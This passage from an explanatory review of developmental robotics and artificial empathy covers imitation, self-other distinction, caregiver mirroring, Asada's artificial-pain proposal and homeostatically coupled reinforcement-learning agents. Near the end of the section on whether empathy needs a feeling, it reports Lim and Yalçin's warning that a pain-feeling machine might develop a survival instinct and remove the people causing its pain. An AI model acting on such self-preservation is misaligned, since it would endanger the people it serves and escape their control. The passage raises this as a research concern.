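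The timing of the improvement also mattered. In the self-paced version, ψ had 21 levels and moved up one whenever the number of clusters had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Waiting for 5, 10 or 20 steps produced a clearer correspondence than waiting for 2. Among the fixed timetables, ψ rising with the square or cube of time worked better than ψ rising at a constant rate or fastest at the start. The successful versions all kept vision poor for a long time and then sharpened it quickly.

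In the simplified count, once the experimenter's gestures have their own cluster, each further sighting strengthens a random command. After another 60 sightings of the waving right arm, the matching command would stand at 21.7 and the others at 11.7, reducing its lead from 7:1 to less than 2:1. Kawai and colleagues ended the training soon after vision became fully sharp, so the early link may have survived partly because the robot stopped learning. Infants keep learning, but their caregivers often imitate them, which would keep renewing the link. As Kawai and colleagues point out, an experimenter who gestures at random makes the robot's task harder than an infant's.

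*Predictive learning* (Nagai, 2019) presents the model as a bridge between two accounts of how infants come to match other people's actions with their own. Meltzoff thinks they are born with the ability to compare the two, while the psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks they learn each match by association. The robot learned its matches, but blurred vision helped by making its own actions look similar to other people's. The experiment shows that this could work, but research on infants would have to show whether they rely on it.

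### A gesture is not a feeling

When the trained robot watched the experimenter wave both hands up and down and then from side to side, its own commands for these gestures became active, which is the basis for imitation. Asada classifies the model as behavioural rather than empathic development, and places it in the earliest part of his sequence, before self and other are fully separated. He considers it relevant to empathy because imitation and empathy seem closely connected.

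To go from copying a gesture to sharing the emotion behind it, a robot would need an internal state that the gesture could evoke. M3-Neony had nothing like the arousal or comfort of the robots that explored tables of toys, so copying a frightened person's movements could not have frightened it. Asada acknowledges that the models in his review leave out emotional states that come from the internal organs, and thinks a robot would need something like homeostasis to have them.

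Blurred vision can merge the robot's view of its own arms with its view of the experimenter's because the robot can see both. An infant cannot see its own face without a mirror, so poor eyesight cannot make it confuse its own smile with its mother's. It must learn the connection between the two in some other way, perhaps from a caregiver who copies its expressions.

The robot's distinction between itself and others is limited as well. It has separate clusters for its own gestures and the experimenter's, but nothing in the program marks either cluster as the robot's own. It also never learns to take turns, because the experimenter provides the delay.

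Nagai later proposed a way to tell the clusters apart, based on prediction. An infant predicts what it will sense next, and the prediction error is the difference between the actual sensation and the predicted one:

e(t+1) = s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1)

With practice, the prediction error for the infant's own body falls almost to zero. Other people remain moderately unpredictable, and Nagai thinks this keeps infants interested in them. The predictability of objects varies more, since a toy is predictable in the infant's hand but much less so otherwise. On this account, the toy on a string would not count as a partner because its swing is too regular, and a caregiver who copied the infant exactly might not either. Nagai adds that a robot that does not yet separate itself from others has difficulty taking another person's perspective, a problem the model does not address.

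### Which body is mine?

In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a robot identify its own body far more directly, using proprioception, the sense of how one's joints are positioned. A fixed external camera filmed the robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 movable joints, together with a person or another robot. For each image, the program received the outlines of both bodies and the first robot's joint positions, and had to choose that robot's outline. It was not given the correct answers or a description of the robot's appearance.

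Chen and colleagues trained the program to take the robot's joint positions at one moment and score the image from that moment higher than images from other times. The joint positions match one of the bodies in the image from the same moment, but probably none in an image from another time, when the robot was in a different posture. To score the images correctly, the program had to learn which posture goes with which joint positions. The body whose posture matches the robot's joint positions is the robot's own.

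The program chose correctly in 99.69 per cent of test images with a person and 99.50 per cent of simulated images with an identical robot, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The second result matters more, because the program could not have relied on the robot's appearance.

The robot then used the outlines it had chosen to learn a three-dimensional model of its body. The model was as accurate as one trained on outlines known to be correct; both had an overlap score of 0.902. When Chen and colleagues deliberately swapped outlines so that only half were right, the score dropped to 0.107. The robot therefore could not have learned what its body was like without telling it from the other one. Using its model, the robot also reached a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts.

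The G1 never confused itself with others while learning to recognise its own body, so a robot can learn this without such a stage. In the M3-Neony experiment, the confusion served to connect other people's actions with the robot's own. The G1's training gave it no such connection, and involved neither a caregiver nor any emotional state.

The method should also work least well when the other body moves in synchrony with the robot, which is the situation that interests Asada most. The second robot in the experiment moved independently. If it had copied the first robot's posture at every moment, both bodies would have matched the joint positions about equally well. A caregiver who moves in step with an infant weakens this cue in the same way, which fits Asada's idea that synchrony makes self and other harder to distinguish. It also suggests why delays and turn-taking would help the infant tell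 them apart.

### Who is touching whom?

Touch provides a cue for telling self from others without vision. An infant who puts a hand to its cheek feels the contact in both the hand and the cheek, but when its mother touches its cheek, it feels the contact only there.

*An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (2019), which covers research on the most basic forms of self, cites evidence that infants can use the difference between double and single touch from birth.

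A cue for telling itself from others matters for a robot with feelings of any kind. The published equations for the comfort-seeking Nao imply that touching itself with its own hand would have comforted it as much as a caregiver's touch.

Engineers can now simulate in some detail what an infant's skin senses. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) describes transferring a real infant's spontaneous movements to a version of MIMo, a simulated infant, with 13,833 touch sensors. Not counting contact with the floor, only some of the sensors became active, in patches where one part of the body touched another.

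The infant in that simulation was alone, but *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) gives MIMo a simulated caregiver to hold it. An actor in a motion-capture suit held and stroked a newborn-sized doll in eight short scenes, for example swaying with it held close, holding it at a distance face to face, or caressing its back. The caregiver repeats the actor's movements with MIMo in its arms. MIMo makes no movements of its own, so its limbs are moved only by the caregiver and the simulated physics.

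The simulator's physics software identifies which two bodies meet at each contact, so the simulator can label every touch on the infant's skin as coming from the infant itself, the caregiver or the environment. It also counts the touches in 50 regions of the body. These labels are for researchers. The infant's own touch signal contains only the active sensors and the forces on them, and the infant does not learn to tell the sources of touch apart.

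Vaculinova and Hoffmann checked the contacts by covering the actor's upper body in wet paint and seeing where it came off on the doll in three poses. The simulation reproduced most of the painted areas but missed touches to the head, largely because a sphere approximates a head's shape poorly. They also compared the simulated infant's touches with those of real infants filmed lying on their backs. The simulated infant's hands touched its body at a broadly similar rate, but mostly where the caregiver's hold pressed them, whereas real infants explore their bodies actively.

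This difference matters for learning to tell self from other. An infant that reaches for its cheek has a motor command as well as two touches, and can use the command to recognize the contact as its own doing. MIMo has only the touches. Two touches alone can be misleading, because a caregiver who supports an infant's back and legs also touches it in two places at once. The infant would have to learn which pairs of touches go with which positions of its limbs, much as the G1 learned which posture went with its joint positions. It would also have to keep learning as it grew. When Vaculinova and Hoffmann replayed the same scenes with a two-month-old body, the caregiver touched the torso relatively more and, in several holds, the legs less.

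Researchers could use the labels to test such learning. A simulated infant that moved by itself would sort its touches without seeing the labels, and researchers would then score its answers against them. Vaculinova and Hoffmann hope eventually to simulate infants and caregivers that respond to each other, which would make the test more realistic. In one useful trial, the caregiver would place the infant's hand against the infant's cheek. An infant that relied on double touch alone would treat the contact as its own action, while one that also tracked its motor commands could tell that someone else had moved its hand.

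## How can a robot learn from a caregiver what feelings look like?

A baby cannot see its own frown, but it may see its mother frown back. It then sees what a feeling looks like while having that feeling, and can connect the two. Several robots learn in this way. While the robot is in some internal state, a caregiver mirrors or responds to that state with a facial expression or tone of voice, and the robot's program strengthens the link between what the robot senses and the state it is in. Later, seeing a frown can bring on the state that used to accompany frowns. M3-Neony, the gesture-matching robot, had no such internal state.

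In *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, Heyes argues that emotional contagion in people also grows from learned links between feelings and their expression, and that nobody has shown an inborn tendency to match other people's feelings. An infant can learn some links alone, because it hears itself cry when it is distressed. It can learn others when it and the people around it react in the same way to an event, as football fans do at a missed penalty. Caregivers who imitate the infant are an important early source of links between feelings and faces. Heyes reports that Western infants spend about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver, that the two match each other's behaviour about once a minute, and that the caregiver does the imitating in 79 per cent of these matches. On these figures, a caregiver would imitate an infant who is awake for ten hours a day about 300 times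 a day.

We can tell from these numbers that infants have the opportunity to learn from mirroring, but not whether they use it. Heyes cites more direct evidence that experience matters, from an experiment on adults. In 1982 Englis and colleagues paired the sight of another person in distress with something pleasant for the observer. After only 16 trials, the observers' faces and bodily responses showed indifference, envy or even something like sadism. Learning can evidently reverse an adult's response, although it might be reshaping a tendency present from birth.

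If links form this way, what a robot learns depends heavily on its caregiver's habits. Suppose a robot is pleased 100 times and displeased 100 times, and counts how often its caregiver smiles while it is in each state.

| Caregiver's habit | Smiles while the robot was pleased | Smiles while it was displeased | What a smile later indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually mirrors the robot | 80 | 20 | Pleasure, by four to one |
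| Always smiles | 100 | 100 | Nothing |
| Smiles mainly to soothe | 20 | 80 | Displeasure, by four to one |

The third caregiver is offering comfort, as many parents do when they smile at a crying baby. A robot that learned only from such a caregiver would take a smile as a sign of distress. The method works if mirroring is more common than this kind of soothing, or if the robot can tell the two apart.

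### Learning from an exaggerated face

*Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting* (Watanabe, Ogino and Asada, 2007) describes a robot that learns from mirroring. "Intuitive parenting" is psychologists' term for things parents do without planning to, such as copying and exaggerating a baby's expression.

The robot's internal state is a point in a space of emotions based on the psychologist James Russell's model, whose main dimensions are pleasure and arousal. Arousal here means how excited or sleepy the robot is, whereas in the Nao robots it rose with novelty. Events around the robot move the point, and the robot's facial expression changes to match. A human caregiver mimics or exaggerates the expression. The robot's camera captures the caregiver's face, and its program uses stored information to classify the caregiver's expression.

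The program then applies Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens the link between two things that are active together. In its simplest form, the rule is:

change in link = learning rate × activity for the expression × activity for the internal state

If a program registers a broader smile as higher activity, exaggerated smiles strengthen the link faster. A smile that produces twice the activity strengthens the link twice as much.

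When Watanabe and colleagues tested the trained robot, it responded to a person's laugh, smile or frown by going into the matching internal state and showing the matching expression. Heyes cites this as proof that associative learning and a parent's mirroring can produce empathic responses. It does prove that in principle, but the conditions were favourable. The designers took the robot's emotions and facial expressions from psychological studies, so its own smile was already linked to pleasure. The robot only had to learn which human face goes with which state, and it had a caregiver there to mirror it.

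Asada regards this learning as a step from emotional contagion to emotional empathy. Empathy, however, would require the robot to know that the feeling is the caregiver's. In the model as described, a frown makes the robot itself displeased, which is contagion. Asada's rough sketch of how a brain might implement the model suggests a remedy, since it places the learner's own state in the amygdala and a reflection of the caregiver's state in the anterior cingulate cortex. A robot with a separate variable for each state could remain pleased while registering that its caregiver was not.

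Exaggeration might also help an infant tell whose feeling it is seeing. The psychologists György Gergely and John Watson, whose work Watanabe and colleagues cite, proposed that when parents mirror an infant's emotion, they exaggerate it partly to mark it as different from their own. An infant sensitive to this would take its mother's exaggerated frown as showing its own feeling and her ordinary frown as showing hers.

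### A low battery and a soothing voice

Angelica Lim and Hiroshi Okuno's robot MEI ("multimodal emotional intelligence") learns from voices. Its internal state, which they call its "gut feeling" in *Developing Robot Emotions through Interaction with Caregivers*, comes from its own hardware. In a simple form of homeostasis, the robot is flourishing when its systems are within their working range and in distress when its battery is low or its motors are too hot.

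In experiments Lim and Okuno published in 2015, human caregivers talked to MEI in motherese, the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. They used comforting and approving tones, which infants hear from about three and six months respectively. MEI synchronised its voice and movements with the caregiver's while it learned which kinds of voice went with which gut feeling.

Speed, intensity, irregularity and extent (how large or small the changes are) can describe both a voice and a movement. The 2013 Nautilus article *How Long Until a Robot Cries?* gives the examples of angry speech, which may be fast, loud and broken, and a person who looks sad because they shuffle with small, uneven steps.

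MEI uses Gaussian mixture models to learn the links. These models represent data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters and give the probability that a new item belongs to each. Suppose that, on a scale of speed from 0 to 1, comforting voices cluster around 0.3 and approving ones around 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both kinds are equally common, a new voice at 0.4 has a 98 per cent chance of being comforting, while one at 0.5 is equally likely to be either. MEI combines all four measures in the same way.

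Lim and Okuno choose between possible models with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = number of parameters × ln(number of examples) − 2 × ln(likelihood of the data)

The model with the lowest score is selected. An extra cluster raises the first part of the score by adding parameters, but usually lowers the second part by helping the model fit the data more closely.

In the test, MEI heard adult emotional voices that were new to it. It associated happy voices with flourishing 90 per cent of the time and sad voices with distress 84 per cent of the time. It could recognise fearful adult voices when caregivers had also trained it with the tone adults use to get a baby's attention. An earlier study tested whether the learning carried over to movement. Lim and Okuno (2014) report in *The MEI Robot* that a model trained only on voices recognised happiness, sadness and fear in the way people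 walked. People who watched and listened to MEI could reliably recognise its expressions of happiness and sadness.

The results are well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two feelings. They are good evidence that motherese resembles adult emotional speech closely enough for a listener to learn about such speech from it. They are weaker evidence about the role of the body, because the battery and motors serve mainly to label the voices. A program trained on the same voices, labelled A and B, would sort new ones just as accurately.

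MEI can still learn from the soothing caregiver in the table, because a comforting voice is slow and soft like a sad one. The robot can learn a useful link between sad voices and distress even if the caregiver isn't sad or imitating it.

The internal state matters more when MEI expresses itself. In Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016), Lim describes how a caregiver's response to a robot's distress shaped the way the robot later expressed it. A robot whose caregiver said "poor robot" in a slow, sorrowful voice later expressed distress with a slow voice and slow movements, while a robot that was scolded expressed it in the intense, aggressive way people associate with anger. By the same rule, the scolded robot should also associate a stranger's angry voice with distress.

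Using the link in reverse also raises a problem that the 2007 robot did not have. That robot's internal state was just a position in a program, so a face could change it directly, but a sad voice cannot drain MEI's battery. Lim notes that, according to Damasio, the brain's representation of the body may differ from the body's actual condition. A robot could therefore share distress if a sad voice changed its representation of its battery while the battery stayed full. If the voice only activates the category "distress", the robot recognises the feeling but does not share it.

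Cynthia Breazeal's group used tone of voice for another purpose, to teach a robot called Leonardo how to feel about objects. In work from 2005 that Lim and Yalçin describe, a person talked to Leonardo about two toys as one would to an infant, and the robot learned from the person's reactions that Big Bird was good and Cookie Monster was bad. A child can learn to avoid a hot stove this way without touching it, but the feeling learned is about the object and not the person speaking.

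### How distress might become anger or fear

MEI has only two gut feelings, while people distinguish many more. In 1932 the psychologist Katharine Bridges proposed, after observing infants, that emotions develop from a general excitement that gradually divides into separate emotions. The timing is uncertain. Research by Michael Lewis suggests that sadness, anger and fear are recognisable within the first year, and that pride, shame and guilt emerge from about two and a half. Lim and Okuno instead cite Linda Camras, who found that negative emotions were not clearly separate even at 11 months and might all be general distress.

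In *Artificial Pain*, Asada presents Watanabe and colleagues' robot as an example of differentiation because it began with only pleasure and displeasure and came to distinguish happiness, surprise and anger. But its designers had already defined the space in which these emotions are located. Asada also describes a 2016 model by Takato Horii and colleagues that uses a single network both to estimate other people's emotions and to generate the robot's own expressions. The network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, learns which signals tend to occur together and can fill in missing ones, so it can infer the emotion behind a face or produce a face to match an emotion.

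Hieida, Horii and Nagai (2018), in *Deep Emotion*, tried to let emotion categories emerge in the model. Their model has three layers. The first quickly evaluates events and the state of the body using built-in rules, and tends to overreact. The second uses memories of past experiences to moderate these reactions. The third predicts what will happen next and learns what to do by trial and error.

Hieida and colleagues partly define an emotion by the action it leads to. The emotion is anger if an event and a bodily state together lead the agent to fight, and fear if they lead it to flee. On this definition, an infant that did the same thing in every unpleasant situation would have only one negative emotion. This emotion would divide into several once the infant learned to act differently in different situations, and a caregiver could influence this by responding to some actions and not to others.

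In a simulated interaction between a mother and infant, the model's network for choosing actions came to represent distinct emotional states. This supports the idea that emotions can become distinct without a programmer listing them in advance. To find out how much the mother contributes, one could compare a mother who responds to the infant with one who makes the same responses at random times. If the same categories emerged in both cases, they would depend little on caregiving.

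The model's reward is also an odd basis for feelings. The agent is rewarded when its evaluation of its situation stays close to the recent average, which Hieida and colleagues call its mood. They describe this as homeostasis, but it discourages only rapid change. A steadily miserable agent would earn as much reward as a steadily content one, and an agent whose body slowly cooled until it died would lose little. MEI's distress is simpler but closer to the usual meaning of homeostasis, because it depends on whether the robot can keep working.

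The Nagai on this paper is Takayuki Nagai. Yukie Nagai, who worked on the robot with blurred vision, now leads a project on "cognitive feelings", which are meant to mediate between perception and emotion. The project began in 2021 and is funded until March 2027.

### From pain to morality

Asada's *Artificial Pain*, from the end of the 2010s, makes a much bolder proposal, offered as a working hypothesis about how a conscious mind might develop. Engineers would first build a robot that can feel pain. The robot would then develop links like those in the gesture-matching robot, which would make it feel pain when it saw others in pain. This emotional contagion would develop into empathy and then into sympathy and compassion, and a basic morality would emerge from these. The robot would then be a moral agent and would itself deserve moral treatment, so the law would have to take account of it.

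Asada distinguishes two kinds of information in pain. One is sensory and covers where the pain is, how strong it is and what it is like. The other makes pain unpleasant and moves the sufferer to do something about it. The two involve different brain regions. A robot would need both, along with a way to reduce pain. For this, Asada draws on the gate theory, which explains why rubbing a bumped elbow helps. Gentle touch interferes with pain signals on their way to the brain. A caregiver's touch could therefore soothe a robot in pain much as it lowers arousal in the comfort-seeking robots, but by a more specific mechanism.

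So far Asada's group has built a touch sensor. A disk containing iron particles sits inside a soft rubber cylinder, near four flat coils. Pressure moves the disk and changes the coils' electrical properties, which lets the sensor estimate the force in three directions. The researchers rubbed the sensor with a finger and hit it with a hammer, and the hammer produced a sharper signal.

The sensor can tell a hard touch from a soft one, which is a small part of the sensory side of pain. Nothing in the test made the hammer blow bad for the robot. Asada lists the remaining steps: connecting the sensory side to the unpleasant side, getting the robot to recall its own pain when it sees someone else's, and getting it to do something that helps. These are most of the steps between a sensor and a moral agent, and Asada calls the development of moral behaviour "the story of fantasy" for now.

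Some evidence from animals supports the idea that having felt pain matters. Heyes cites studies in which rodents froze or squeaked when they saw another animal receive a shock, but only if they had received shocks themselves. This fits Asada's proposal better than his own earlier example of a mouse that learned to fear a tone without ever having had a shock. The two findings may concern different things, since one is an immediate reaction to another animal and the other is a learned fear of a sound. Neither shows that an animal that shares pain will behave morally. Heyes points out that a person who catches someone's distress may comfort them or make things worse.

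### Does empathy need a feeling behind it?

When a robot says it is sorry that someone had a bad day, the person might reasonably ask whether it feels sorry. Lim and Yalçin (March 2026) argue that authentic empathy would need both the essential features of human empathy, including feeling, and a developmental process like the one that produces it in people. They compare it to a theme park's copy of a castle, which can have the right towers and parapets but would be more convincing if skilled artisans had built it by eighteenth-century methods.

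Lim and Yalçin use the Roomba to show why behaviour is not enough for feeling. The vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, yet few people think it feels bad about the battery. A designer could add an artificial insula, named after a brain region that helps turn bodily states into feelings. It would register problems such as a low battery or a stuck wheel as negative and pass this on to the rest of the system. But a designer could also write all this as a list of problems and responses, and Lim and Yalçin doubt that such a robot would truly feel. They think it would also have to learn what its states mean by living through them with other people.

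People in grief often turn to someone who has suffered a similar loss, because that person knows things about grief that are hard to learn from a description. Similarly, a robot that had gone through distress and been comforted might be able to draw on that experience in situations its programmers had not foreseen.

It is less clear why the history should matter in itself. Suppose a robot grows up with a family for two years and an engineer then copies its memory into a second, identical robot. Both would respond to a crying child in the same way, for the same internal reasons, though only one had met the family. If the copy's empathy is just as authentic, development is one way to produce the right mechanism, and others might also work. Lim and Yalçin partly accept this, since they suggest that robots could draw on shared experience.

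The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel hold that empathy lies in the coordination between partners, each of whom affects how the other feels and acts, so they reject the search for a hidden feeling. Their case is strongest for empathy between people, since nobody can inspect a friend's inner state to check whether the friend's sympathy is real. People go by how the friend's face, voice and actions adjust to theirs over time, and by whether they themselves respond. If empathy between people consists of this coordination, a robot that can take part in it has some empathy of its own and is not faking a feeling that it ought to have.

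In studies reviewed by Lim and Yalçin, people who played a game against a virtual character called MAX found it strange that MAX cheered when they won, because an opponent would not normally do that. They were most irritated by a version without emotions, and felt less negative when MAX responded to their frustration with a calming gesture. An expression that is friendly in one relationship can be wrong in another, whatever internal state produces it. But these findings are about what people like in a partner, and a good actor could provide that without having the feelings.

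Confidence tricksters are the obvious difficulty for Damiano and Dumouchel's account of empathy as coordination. A trickster may coordinate with a lonely victim better than the victim's own children do, yet feel only contempt. Damiano and Dumouchel could reply that the coordination fails once he takes the money, so it was never as good as it seemed. That reply works for tricksters who are found out, but it doesn't help with someone who weeps over a stranger's letter and never answers it. Most people would say that this reader feels empathy, although the reader and the writer have not coordinated at all.

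The caregiver-trained robots do not settle whether empathy requires an internal state, because they have both an internal state and a history of interaction. An experiment could separate the effects of the two by comparing MEI with a robot that had learned the same expressions, but whose expressions were not connected to its battery or motors. If people coordinated equally well with both robots, even in unfamiliar situations, the internal state would be unnecessary for empathy as Damiano and Dumouchel understand it. Lim and Yalçin could still say that the second robot did not feel anything.

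Engineers would need to build a machine that can feel pain only if coordination is not enough and authentic empathy requires felt distress. Lim and Yalçin ask whether any benefit could justify building one. They also warn that such a machine would want to reduce its pain and might develop something like a survival instinct. It could then try to remove the sources of its pain, possibly including the people who came to it for empathy. Testing Asada's proposal would also mean hurting a robot repeatedly to see whether it became moral. If it did, then by his own argument the robot would have deserved better treatment.

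## Does sharing another's state make an agent help?

Asada hoped that a robot able to feel pain could grow into a moral one. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Damasio, argued more urgently in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023) that machines without feeling or vulnerability are a danger to people. They thought research on artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour by concentrating on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses. They wanted artificial agents to have something to lose and to share feelings as well as recognise them. Margaret Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI has to treat whatever helps or hurts other people as though it were happening to itself.

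In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025) examines the popular comparison between AI agents and psychopaths and counts a lack of moral emotions among the traits they share. But a lack of feeling only makes an agent indifferent, and whether indifference does harm depends on the agent's goals.

The 2023 argument is that an agent must be vulnerable itself before it can care about anyone else's vulnerability, and that someone else's trouble must become the agent's own before the agent will help. Kingson Man, another of the ten authors, worked with Naoto Yoshida to test the second claim. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) reported their first simulations. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) added an agent that learns to read its partner's expression.

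### Relief as a reward

Both papers use homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2011. The agent senses an internal state, such as its energy, and a function called the drive measures how far that state is from a set point. The reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

β is a constant that scales the reward. A meal rewards a hungry agent because it lowers the drive, but it does nothing for a full one. A slow decline costs the agent reward, which was not true of the mood-based reward in Hieida and colleagues' model.

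Yoshida and Man also want the agent to have a vulnerable body, meaning that the agent is less able to look after itself when it is in poor condition.

### One supply of food

The first task imitates experiments by de Waal, who separated two capuchin monkeys with a mesh and found that a monkey with food would share it with one that had none. In the simulation, an agent called the Possessor has the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

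Yoshida and Man gave the Possessor a preference of 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low. The drive is the negative natural logarithm of the preference:

drive at high energy = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05

drive at low energy = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00

In two of the four conditions, the Possessor's drive also includes half of the Partner's. This is homeostatic coupling:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

A hungry Partner therefore adds about 1.5 to a well-fed Possessor's drive, raising it from 0.05 to 1.55. A well-fed Partner adds only 0.03.

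| Condition | Does the Possessor sense the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count in the Possessor's? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

These rules are simple enough that we can work out what the Possessor should do. The next table shows the expected change in its drive over one step, and the choice with the lower number is better.

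| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Eat, uncoupled | Pass, uncoupled | Eat, coupled | Pass, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0 | +0.29 | +0.15 | +0.29 |
| High | Low | 0 | +0.29 | 0 | −1.18 |
| Low | High | −2.94 | 0 | −2.80 | 0 |
| Low | Low | −2.94 | 0 | −2.94 | −1.47 |

Without coupling, eating is better in every row. A hungry Possessor that passes food stays hungry, and a well-fed one has a 10 per cent risk of becoming hungry. Seeing the Partner's energy doesn't change these numbers. With coupling, passing is better in the second row, where the Possessor has eaten and the Partner has not. Any coupling weight above 0.1 would reverse the choice there.

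Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times and measured how long both agents lasted, up to 2,000 steps. Episodes stayed short in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions and became long in the two coupled conditions, "affective" and "full". In the affective condition, the Possessor passed food often because it could not tell when the Partner needed it. The one-step calculation implies that a well-fed Possessor should pass food once the chance that the Partner is hungry exceeds 11 per cent, and that chance is already 19 per cent two steps after a meal. In the full condition, the Possessor could see the Partner's energy and passed food more selectively.

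### Carrying food to a partner

Helping takes several steps in the second task. The Partner is stuck at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other, so the Possessor has to pick up the food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy now varies continuously, with a set point of 0. Each agent loses 0.003 at every step and gains 0.1 from a meal, and its drive is the square of its energy. If the Partner's energy rises from −0.5 to −0.4, its drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16. With β at 100 and a coupling weight of 0.5, the Possessor receives a reward of 4.5 for that delivery. Feeding a Partner that is already above its set point reduces the Possessor's reward.

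Only the coupled Possessors learned to deliver food. Helping took fairly little time, since a round trip on which the Possessor feeds both agents takes 12 steps and a meal lasts each of them about 33 steps. In the affective condition, the Possessor fed the Partner at many different energy levels, and the Partner's drive varied widely.

In the third task, both agents move freely on a two-dimensional field and either can help the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it. Random accidents also disable each agent about once every 2,000 steps. This is the only task in which hunger weakens an agent before ending the episode, so only this task clearly meets Yoshida and Man's definition of vulnerability. Again, helping appeared only with coupling. In one sequence from the affective condition, an agent fetched food for its immobile partner, which could then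 move again.

### Reading a partner through oneself

In these three tasks, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level or drive. Animals have to infer these from faces and behaviour, so Yoshida and Man added expressions. A fixed, randomly generated neural network turns an agent's energy into an expression, five numbers that both agents can observe. The Possessor trains a second network, the self-decoder, to estimate its own energy from its own expression. It then applies this decoder to the Partner's expression, and the estimated energy determines the Partner's share of the drive.

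Yoshida and Man tested this in the food-sharing task and on the grid. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived on the grid, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from 20 runs. For comparison, they also tried untrained decoders.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, sees the raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, receives the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
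| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, sees the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, receives the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats would starve after about 333 steps. The averages in the cognitive rows are close to that, so those Possessors hardly helped, however well they could read the Partner.

In the full condition, training the decoder more than doubled survival. The evidence is weaker in the affective condition, where the two intervals overlap widely. Surprisingly, an untrained decoder also helped a lot. Yoshida and Man suspect this is related to energy being continuous, because it did not happen in the food-sharing task. Perhaps a random network's output still changes with the Partner's energy, so a Possessor trying to lower that output sometimes feeds the Partner by chance. The very wide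 intervals would fit this explanation.

### A motive the programmer supplied

The coupled drive is a sum, so the reward is a sum too:

Possessor's reward = reward for its own relief + 0.5 × reward for the Partner's relief

A programmer who only wanted to reward the Possessor for feeding the Partner could write the same formula. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) explain in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that earlier "prosocial" agents worked this way, by adding other agents' rewards to their own. The experiments show that information about a partner's need is useless to an agent with no motive to act on it, but they do not show that the motive has to be a shared feeling.

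In the affective condition, according to the published equations, the network that selects the Possessor's actions receives the Possessor's own energy level but not the Partner's. The Partner's drive affects only the reward used in training. After training, a Possessor would therefore give food to a full Partner as often as to a hungry one. By the definitions in the first section, this is not affective empathy, and it is hard to call it emotional contagion.

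An uncoupled Possessor has no selfish reason to help, even though its own episode ends if the Partner starves, because the reward doesn't favor a longer life. In the food-sharing task, a well-fed Possessor that eats at every step has a constant drive and receives no reward, whether the episode lasts ten steps or 2,000. If each further step alive had carried a reward, the cognitive condition might also have produced helping.

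Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a hand-written controller that does not learn. It predicts how each action would change its own internal state and chooses the action with the best score. Distress is the shortfall from the energy set point, and coupling adds some of the partner's:

coupled distress = own distress + λ × partner's distress

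In a one-step task, the agent began with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent ate the food when λ was below about 0.91 and passed it to its partner when λ was higher. Passing the food left the agent with 0.54 instead of 0.79 and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or replaced the partner's signal with an incorrect one.

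Sanyal argues that this is more than a relabelled social reward, because the score contains no separate term for the partner's welfare. The distinction is a fine one, since one of the four variables in the score is the coupled distress, which includes the partner's share. Sanyal concedes that the uncoupled agent had no other way for its partner's state to influence its choice, so the result is weak evidence about richer systems. In a longer task, where the agent had to carry food along a corridor, coupling led to a rescue when the task used little energy. When it used a medium or high amount, the agent did not help at any weight Sanyal tried.

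The claim about vulnerability is still untested, because every helper in these simulations had needs of its own. A Possessor that never got hungry, and whose only drive was the Partner's, would pass food at every step and keep the Partner in perfect condition, because the Possessor's own hunger is the only thing that competes with helping in the food-sharing task. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that such an agent would not understand hunger. The decoder experiment partly supports this, because a Possessor that had never been short of energy could not learn to recognise a hungry expression from its own experience. If so, vulnerability helps an agent recognise distress, but its concern must have another source.

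### Whose hunger is it?

Yoshida and Man write that their agents show that empathy can be learned. The agents do learn to help and to decode expressions, but their program already contains two things that an infant would have to work out.

The Possessor receives its own energy level and the Partner's expression through separate inputs, and the program adds the two drives in the right proportions, so the Possessor never has to learn which hunger is its own. An infant that felt distress while its mother was upset would have no separate inputs to tell it whose distress it was. In the two-dimensional task, the agents also share one network and pool their experience, so each learns alongside a copy of itself.

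The two agents also produce their expressions by exactly the same mechanism, so a decoder that works on the Possessor's expression must also work on the Partner's. The Possessor can also observe its own expression as easily as the Partner's. A baby has neither advantage, so it needs something like the mirroring through which Watanabe and colleagues' robot learned to connect a caregiver's expression with its own state.

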